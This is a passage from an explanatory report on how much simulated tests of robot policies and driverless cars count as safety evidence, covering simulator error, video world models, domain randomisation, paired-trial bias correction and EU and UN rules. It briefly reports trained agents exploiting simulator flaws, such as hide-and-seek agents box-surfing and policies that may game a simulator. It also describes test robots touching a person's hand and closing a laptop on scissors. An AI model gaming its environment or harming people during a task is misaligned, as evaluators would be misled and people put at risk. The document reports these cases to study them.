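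This bound describes the worst case. The real error comes close to it if, for example, the brakes have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing at each step, every brake failure causes a crash, and the simulator omits brake failures. The simulated crash risk would then be zero and the real one 0.995%.

Usually the error is much smaller. Many mistakes, such as drawing the clouds wrongly, have nothing to do with the event. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. Some systems also correct themselves. If the simulator puts a car two centimetres too far to the left, the car's steering will bring it back to the middle of the lane within a few seconds.

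For many physics engines the bound isn't useful. If a simulator with no randomness always places a car one millimetre from where the real car would be, the two outcomes never match exactly, so *e* is 1 and the bound allows any error. Yet the millimetre probably doesn't matter. It does matter whether small differences shrink, as they do for the car in its lane, or grow, as they do when a ball hits a stack of cubes.

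The calculation also assumes that *e* holds in every state. Engineers normally measure a simulator's accuracy in ordinary states, where they have plenty of data, and then rely on it in dangerous ones, where they have little or none.

### Video models outside their training data

This problem is easiest to study in learned simulators, because researchers can control the training data. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on up to 3 million short clips of moving balls. The clips came from a simple hand-written simulator, so the team knew how the balls should move.

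For a ball moving at constant speed, one of the larger models had a velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 caused by measurement alone. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A smaller model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips.

The models seemed to imitate the most similar clip from training. The team trained one model only on clips of fast balls, some moving left and some moving right. When they gave it a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn round and go left. They trained another on red balls and blue squares, and it turned every red square they gave it into a ball.

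Kang and colleagues had more success with new combinations of familiar objects. People judged 67% of the clips physically abnormal when the model had trained on 6 combinations, but only 10% when it had trained on 60. This is encouraging for safety testing, since many accidents involve unusual combinations of ordinary things. But those 60 were most of the 70 possible combinations, and real traffic has too many for anyone to record most of them.

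Those models were small and trained only on simple shapes. More recent tests use large models trained on ordinary video. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prompted three openly available models to generate motion with particular physical constants. When they prompted one of them, CogVideoX, for a thrown ball under gravity of 5 to 15 metres per second squared, the requested value had almost no effect on the gravity in the clip, which depended on the random seed instead.

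A second model showed the same pattern with bouncing balls. The motion in individual clips was smooth and convincing but had the wrong constant, so a viewer who checked only whether it looked natural would have missed the error. Khanbayov and Kurban used plain drawn shapes, which are unlike most of the models' training video, so the models may do better on realistic scenes.

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on more realistic household scenes. They gave each model a first frame and a description that included gravity, friction and speed. They measured the physics in the resulting clip by running a hand-written simulator of the same scene with different values until its motion matched the clip's.

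| Quantity | Lowest typical error among ten models | Error when measuring correct videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 73.5% | 3.6% |
| Friction | 68.7% | 1.4% |
| Starting speed | 53.5% | 1.1% |

MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error of the models tested. But in one of its clips, which was supposed to have the Moon's gravity of 1.62 metres per second squared, the motion fitted a value of 11.8, higher than the Earth's.

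The team also made 51 pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one, a sliding book tips a can onto a shelf only if the book is moving fast enough. The best model got both outcomes right in 42% of the cases the team could judge, but its prompts often described the outcome. Without those descriptions, no model got above 12%. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, where a small difference in speed can separate a near miss from a crash.

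Ordinary measures of video quality would not have revealed any of this. A still image of the first frame beat all ten models on two standard measures of similarity to the correct video and on one measure of position error.

Some results are encouraging. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six existing video models on 5,206 clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. None of the models could produce a normal swing before this training, but afterwards all six reproduced resonance, the large swings that occur when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural frequency.

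Five of the six models also learned that wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones, 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. By the team's measure, this effect accounted for less than 1% of the lamp's motion in the training clips, and the training did not reward the models for obeying a physical law. A video model can evidently learn a law from the right data and apply it to earthquakes that were not in its training data.

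Only one video model reliably made a lamp released at 60 degrees begin to swing when given a single still frame. The others needed two seconds of motion first. In related tests, Li and colleagues found that the models learned steady motion more faithfully than brief impacts. A crash is a brief impact that usually involves several physical laws in quick succession. *Apple-π* (2026) found that such sequences were harder for video models than one law at a time, and that the models did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

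Video models may learn more physics than their clips show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether a clip was physically plausible, even though the model's own clips broke the same laws. Developers could use this knowledge to improve the models, but anyone running tests in a simulator has to rely on what it produces.

Hand-written simulators can also be wrong in situations that nobody checked. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) simulated rolling objects with Genesis, a widely used physics engine, but calculated the motion in collisions without it, because rigid objects in Genesis effectively don't bounce. Most of the training clips in *PhysResponse* come from Genesis, so a video model trained on them may learn the same fault.

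### Causes missing from the simulator

The tester who overlooked debris on the road could have found it by running more simulated trips, because the simulator occasionally produced debris. But more runs won't reveal an event that the simulator can't generate.

Many simulators don't model sensors, so their tests can easily omit sensor faults. The test-track study of trained traffic left sensors out, so a camera missing a simulated car could not have caused any of its tests to fail.

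People's reactions are hard to simulate because people learn. A model based on today's recordings of pedestrians describes how they behave around human drivers. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop for them, they may step into the road more often. The recordings can't contain this change because the driverless cars would cause it.

Real use uncovers some of the causes that nobody thought to simulate, as Waymo's recalls did. For causes they already know about, researchers can measure the harm done by leaving one out. *AffordSim* (2026) trained robot policies in simulation to pick up a banana and put it on a plate, then tested them in the real world. The best policy succeeded in 50% of trials when training varied the lighting, the background and the position of the objects. Success fell to 30% without the changes of background, and to 10% without the changes of position. Each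 figure comes from only ten trials, but the drop from five successes to one is probably not just luck.

### Noise, randomisation and calibration

The oldest remedy is to add noise. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, at the University of Sussex, evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulation and then ran them on the real robot. The controllers transferred best when the noise in the simulated sensors and motors was about as large as the noise in the real ones. Real sensor readings always vary a little, but in a simulation without noise, evolution can produce a controller that depends on a sensor always giving exactly the same reading.

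Jakobi later extended the idea with simulators that modelled only the few features of the world that the behaviour needed. Everything else varied so much from one run to the next that a controller relying on it would fail. This made simulators simpler as well as safer to use, because the programmer didn't have to get the remaining features right.

Domain randomisation applies much the same idea to modern training. At the start of each rollout, the program draws a set of parameters ξ, such as friction, mass and the delay before a motor responds, from a distribution *p*(ξ). It then looks for the policy π with the highest average score:

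average over ξ drawn from *p*(ξ) of score(π, ξ)

Suppose one policy scores 100 by exploiting one particular value of friction and 0 at 99 other values, while a second policy scores 60 at all 100. The first policy scores higher when friction is fixed at the value it exploits, but when friction is drawn at random from the 100 values, it averages 1 and the second averages 60.

Engineers usually combine randomisation with calibration, which means fitting the simulator to measurements of the real machine. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) describes how one team did this for a robot arm and hand. They moved each real joint back and forth with a series of smooth commands, recorded the motion, and gave the simulated joints the same commands, adjusting their stiffness and damping until the motions matched. They then randomised properties of the objects the hand would hold, such as mass, friction and bounciness.

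The benefits can be large. *RoboSeek* (2025) gives success rates for a robot arm on four tasks.

| Task | Simulation | Real robot, trained without randomisation | Real robot, trained with randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbecue | 90% | 20% | 70% |
| Pour milk | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Scoop cereal | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Pour food | 80% | 20% | 60% |

More randomisation isn't always better. *AffordSim* varied how far the banana and plate could move during training, while the real test kept them within 10 centimetres. The best policy's success rate rose from 10% with no variation to 50% with 20 centimetres, then fell to 40% with 30 centimetres. The drop is a single trial out of ten, so it may be chance. The wider ranges also came with up to nine times as many training examples, so the extra data may explain some of the improvement.

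A policy trained on too wide a range of simulated conditions can become overcautious, while too narrow a range may leave out the real conditions. Some methods adjust the range automatically, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that they still vary only the parameters someone chose to include. Varying colours and lighting, for instance, doesn't prepare a policy for a motor that responds late.

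Randomising a simulated world does not remove exploits that depend on a rule that stays the same. In their hide-and-seek experiments, Baker and colleagues randomised the rooms, the walls and the number of boxes and players, but agents still learned to surf on boxes. The exploit worked in every arena because the same rule always let agents push themselves along without touching the ground.

Another option is to focus the simulation on known weaknesses. *Fail2Progress* (2025) describes a system that generates simulated training data similar to failures the robot has already had. It succeeded in 86% of trials, compared with 48% for a version that used general randomisation. This is a sensible way to teach a robot to stop dropping things, but it is much less useful for preparing for a catastrophe, because the first failure has to happen before the method can learn from it.

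### Why a working robot doesn't confirm the failure rate

For a policy to transfer, reality only has to fall within or near the range of worlds the policy trained on. The simulator can get the frequency of every condition wrong and still produce a good policy. But an estimate of the policy's failure rate depends on those frequencies, as the example of sudden cut-ins showed.

Suppose a braking policy fails in 1% of runs on ice, where friction is below 0.2, and never on other surfaces. To teach it about ice, the engineers draw friction evenly between 0.1 and 1.0, so 11% of the training runs are icy and the simulated failure rate is 0.11%. If only one real trip in 1,000 is icy, the real failure rate is 0.001%, about a hundredth of the simulated one.

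A tester who knows how often real roads are icy can correct for simulating too many icy roads by reweighting the runs, as in importance sampling. Reweighting can't correct for a cause of failure that the simulator leaves out, which makes the simulated failure rate too low. A simulator can easily have both errors, so the tester may not know whether its failure rate is too high or too low.

Calibration doesn't solve the problem either, because two errors can cancel out. *PhysResponse* gives the example of an object sliding on a level surface, which slows down at a rate of μ*g*, the friction coefficient times gravity. A simulator with half the correct gravity and twice the correct friction would match every measurement of sliding objects, but a dropped object would take 41% too long to fall. Gravity is known, but a robot has many paired quantities that nobody knows in advance, such as the stiffness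 of a joint and the weight it carries.

Calibration data also come mostly from normal operation. Moving a healthy joint back and forth shows how stiff it is, but not how often a cable will snag or a gear will break.

Mathematical guarantees are limited too. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on the reality gap under domain randomisation hold only if the agent has a finite set of actions. Most robot motors accept any value within a range, so those bounds don't apply to them.

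Even when transfer has gone well, a simulated failure rate can be far too low. In *RoboSeek*, the failure rates on four tasks were 10%, 5%, 10% and 20% in simulation and 30%, 10%, 25% and 40% in reality, which is two to three times as high. *RoboSeek* describes the gap between simulation and reality as small, which is reasonable if the aim is to get a robot to pour milk rather than to predict how often it will fail.

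The team could discover this in a few dozen trials because the failures were common and harmless. A tester couldn't safely correct for a much rarer failure by tripling its simulated rate, because spilled milk and a one-in-a-million accident probably have different causes, and the simulator may model one far better than the other.

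## How much a simulated result counts as evidence

A simulated result can be good evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another. Learned simulators now tend to rank robot policies correctly but get their success rates wrong. A few dozen real trials can correct those rates, but they can't correct the estimated rate of a one-in-a-million accident, because the accident will almost never happen in so few trials. Regulators accept simulation as part of the case that a driverless car is safe, alongside tests on tracks and roads.

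### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Engineers usually check a simulator in three stages. In verification, they confirm that the program solves its equations correctly. In validation, they compare its results with reality to see whether it is accurate enough for its purpose. They then work out how uncertain its results are. EU Regulation 2022/1426 (available on EUR-Lex), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets out these checks for simulated driving tests.

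A simulator might predict a car's braking distance. With steady braking, a car at speed *v* on a road with friction coefficient μ stops in *v*²/(2μ*g*). At 20 metres per second and a friction coefficient of 0.7, that is 29.1 metres.

To verify the program, engineers can compare its result with this exact answer. A program that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds and uses the speed at the start of each step gives about 30.1 metres. Halving the step should halve the error, and if it doesn't, the code probably has a bug. Engineers can also vary the inputs to see which ones matter most. A 10% increase in speed adds 21% to the distance, while a 10% drop in friction adds 11%.

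Validating the simulator requires tests with a real car. Suppose the car takes 31 metres to stop on a test track, 2 metres more than the simulator predicted, perhaps because the brakes engage a tenth of a second late. That error hardly matters if the question is whether the car can stop for an obstacle 60 metres away, but it matters a great deal if the obstacle is 30 metres away. The EU regulation therefore defines validation in relation to the simulator's intended uses.

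Even a validated simulator needs inputs that nobody knows exactly. If friction could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the formula gives 25 to 34 metres, and the manufacturer has to leave a safety margin to match. The regulation also requires manufacturers to estimate the uncertainty from the model's own assumptions, for example by comparing different models. That comparison won't help if all the models leave out the same thing, such as the delay in the brakes.

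### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Testers can measure a simulator's bias and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robots. They pick test conditions at random, simulate all of them, and run the real robot in a random few. If *S* is a simulated outcome and *R* a real one, the estimate of real performance is

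(mean of *S* over *N* simulated cases) + (mean of *R* − *S* over *n* paired cases)

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated cases. Testers run another 50 cases both in simulation, where it succeeds 39 times, and in reality, where it succeeds 34 times. The success rate in reality is 10 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate is 70%. This estimate is right on average no matter how biased the simulator is, as long as all the cases come from the same range of conditions.

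If the two sets of cases are separate, the variance of the estimate is

Var(*S*)/*N* + Var(*R* − *S*)/*n*

Simulated trials are easy to add, so the first term can be tiny. The second depends on how often the paired outcomes disagree. Suppose only the simulated robot succeeds in six of the 50 cases and only the real robot succeeds in one. The standard error is then 5.3 points, compared with 6.6 for the 50 real trials alone. Reaching 5.3 points without a simulator would take about 79 real trials.

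Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, improve on this by multiplying the simulated outcomes by a number that reflects how informative they are. With the best choice of that number, the variance is

(Var(*R*)/*n*) × (1 − *r*² × *N*/(*N* + *n*))

where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the same case. As *N* grows, the factor on the right approaches 1 − *r*², which is the most that simulation can reduce the number of real trials.

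For example, measuring a 70% success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² = 84 real trials. If *r* is 0.8, 1 − *r*² is 0.36, so about 84 × 0.36 = 30 paired trials are enough with unlimited simulation, or 32 with 1,000 extra simulated trials.

The table shows how many paired trials replace 100 real ones when simulated trials are unlimited. The last column assumes that real and simulated outcomes vary equally.

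| Correlation in the same case | With the best scaling | Without scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2 |

A moderately good simulator therefore saves fewer real trials than one might expect, and a poor one makes the estimate worse if its scores aren't scaled. Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They saved just over 25% of the real trials when the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and just over 20% when it was 0.59. These savings fell short of the ideal 52% and 35% because they didn't scale the simulated scores and used cautious confidence intervals that hold for any number of trials.

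In another test, they placed the objects only in positions where the robot usually did well. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. Safety testing could have the same problem, because a system that nearly always succeeds leaves little variation for a simulator to predict.

Luo and colleagues also train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene. This can raise the correlation considerably, but pairs used for training can't also be used in the estimate.

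### Why paired trials miss the extreme event

Suppose a system fails once in a million trials and the testers run 200 pairs of real and simulated trials. The chance that any of the real trials contains a failure is 0.02%. If the simulator also rarely fails, all 200 pairs will almost certainly agree, so the correction and its measured variance will both be zero. The corrected estimate will then equal the simulated failure rate but misleadingly appear to have passed a check.

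By the rule of three, if 200 pairs of simulated and real trials all match, the two could still disagree in up to 1.5% of cases, which is 15,000 times the failure rate of one in a million. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take 3 million matching pairs, and that many real trials without a failure would establish the same bound on the failure rate without a simulator.

Luo and colleagues say in a footnote that their method is not meant for measuring extreme outcomes or targeting known failures, though they consider both critical. Testers can partly work around this limitation by pairing a measurement that every trial provides, such as the shortest time to a collision during a drive. But a simulator that predicts near misses well may still predict crashes poorly.

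### Gemini robots inside a video model

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports one of the larger comparisons between simulated and real robots, with more than 1,600 real trials. The company trained its video model Veo 2 further on robot data to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after a given movement. A policy chooses a movement, Veo generates the resulting pictures, and the policy reacts to them. Each simulated trial lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

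The team compared eight versions of a Gemini robot policy on five tasks, such as putting a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with spelling mistakes or in another language. Veo ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

A correlation can be high even when every simulated success rate is wrong. If three policies succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials and in 20%, 30% and 40% of simulated ones, the correlation is perfect. The team's ranking measure, mean maximum rank violation, uses only the order of the simulated rates. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order with it, then averages these gaps across all policies. If the simulator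 swaps the first two of three policies with real success rates of 50%, 55% and 80%, the score is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.033. A score of zero means the simulator ranked all the policies correctly.

The team also used an image editor to change the scenes, then rebuilt the changed scenes with real objects. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, Veo correctly predicted that adding soft toys as distractions would do the least harm, changing the background more, and asking for an unfamiliar object the most. The correlation was 0.86 and the ranking score 0.06, though the simulated success rates were again too low. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would correlate that strongly about 7% of the time.

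The videos also showed why the policy failed with unfamiliar objects. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, which had appeared in its training.

For the safety tests, the team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

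These tests found real faults without putting anyone at risk, but they can't be used to estimate an injury rate because the team chose the scenes for their hazards, not for how common they are in homes. Veo also makes mistakes when the robot handles small objects, and sometimes an object appears from nowhere, so researchers need to check a simulated accident before treating it as a fault in the policy.

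### Newer comparisons

Several studies in 2026 found even closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies in a learned simulator and found a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. *ProWorld* (2026) reported 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reported 0.983 for six policies, but gave its simulator each policy's sequence of actions in advance. The policies never had to react to the generated pictures, so errors in those pictures couldn't affect their actions.

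None of these figures can go into the 1 − *r*² formula, because they compare average success rates across policies, while the formula needs the correlation between individual trials. A simulator might correctly predict that three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, but predict which trials will succeed no better than chance. Its correlation across policies would be perfect, but it wouldn't reduce the number of real trials needed to measure any one of them. Badithela and colleagues found that predicting the outcome from a particular starting position is extremely hard, partly because a real robot can succeed from that position once and fail the next time.

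High correlations are also easier to get when the policies differ widely. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates. Developers often face this problem when they compare successive versions of a policy.

Simulated success rates can be too low or too high. In *DREAM* (2026), they were 7 to 14 points too low in all but one comparison, though the simulator still ranked the policies well. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), they were slightly too high. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found its simulated tasks too easy, but it ran only five real trials per task and policy. *ProWorld* suggests that scores may be too high partly because a video model can show a successful grasp when the real gripper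 would have missed. Testers therefore have to measure each simulator's bias instead of applying a standard correction to all of them.

Simulators can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested five simulators generating video in only two sampling steps. Some of them then ranked the policy Octo above another policy, OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order, while others kept the right order.

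A simulator that once ranked policies well may also stop doing so. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports that results from SIMPLER, an earlier simulator that helped establish this kind of testing, no longer correlate strongly with real-world results for recent general-purpose policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a new policy may reach situations that older ones never did, or exploit a flaw in the simulator. Developers therefore need to repeat validation as their policies improve.

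### What regulators accept

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer can use simulation to support the approval of a driverless vehicle if it shows that the simulator is credible. The manufacturer must describe the simulator's assumptions and limits, document how it was checked, keep every version that produced evidence, and put all this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority reviews the handbook and may run its own physical tests. The outcome defines the "envelope", or range of conditions, in which the simulator can support the assessment.

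The manufacturer has to set and justify its own limit on how far simulated and real results may differ for each purpose, and the regulation sets no general limit. This makes sense because a 2-metre error can be harmless in one test and fatal in another, but it relies heavily on the authority's ability to challenge the manufacturer's choice.

The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios. A manufacturer can check this for ordinary driving by holding back some real drives and using the simulator to predict them, but it has no real drives to hold back for a rare catastrophe.

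The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March. In June the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two parallel sets of rules on automated driving, which have different legal effects:

- The Global Technical Regulation is a common standard that countries can write into their own law. Twelve members of the forum, including the EU, China and the United States, voted for it on June 24, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).
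- UN Regulation 185 would let countries recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft in late July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

Regulation 185 was therefore still pending in early December 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

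Both texts contain the same technical requirements. The manufacturer has to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that the vehicle is safe, so simulation alone isn't enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment proposed shortly before the vote requires the manufacturer to document the scope and limits of each simulator. The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that authorities judge whether the simulated evidence is suitable and can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

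UN working groups are discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules, and GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

### Supporting a safety claim or only finding faults

On one view, simulation can support a claim of safety if engineers know how large its errors are. The EU regulation reflects this view in describing a sufficiently accurate simulator as a "virtual proving ground". If a braking simulator is accurate to within 3 metres, and the simulated car stops with 15 metres to spare, that is good evidence that the real car will stop in time. Engineers already accept calculations with safety margins for bridges and aircraft, so it would be odd to reject them for cars.

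The opposing view is that simulation can only reveal faults. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point about software around 1970, arguing that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A simulated failure shows engineers what to look for, and they can often reproduce it safely, as the Gemini team did with props. A simulation without failures gives them nothing comparable to check. The limits on the simulation's error are based on conditions that someone thought to test, so they don't cover causes of failure that the programmers left out.

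Real driving includes causes of accidents that nobody thought of, roughly as often as they occur. A clean record on the road therefore limits the total risk from known and unknown causes together, at least while conditions stay the same, while a billion clean simulated miles limit only the risk from causes in the simulator. Defenders of the first view can reply that real tests are limited too, since no test fleet meets every possible danger, but this doesn't remove the difference.

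An inaccurate simulator can still provide evidence for claims that testers can check directly. If paired trials show that it overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points, the corrected rate is evidence. The fault-finding view is too strict about such claims, and the disagreement mostly disappears once the claim is specific.

| Claim | What simulation contributes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
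| The robot can injure someone in this way | An example of the failure | A safe reproduction with the real robot |
| The new policy is better than the old one | A ranking | Evidence that the simulator ranks similar policies correctly |
| The robot succeeds in about 70% of ordinary tasks | Many trials | Paired real trials to correct the bias |
| The car stops in time on a dry road | A prediction with a margin | Track tests over the same range of speeds and surfaces |
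| The car causes a death less than once in 100 million miles | Failures to fix, and estimates for known causes | Very long experience on real roads |

The first row fits the fault-finding view, and the next three fit the view that simulation can support a claim if its errors are bounded. The last row is the hardest case, because a company can't collect the necessary miles before it puts the cars on the road. The EU regulation deals with this partly by continuing the assessment after approval. Manufacturers have to report serious incidents without delay and show every year that the vehicles' safety on the road is consistent with the pre-sale assessment.
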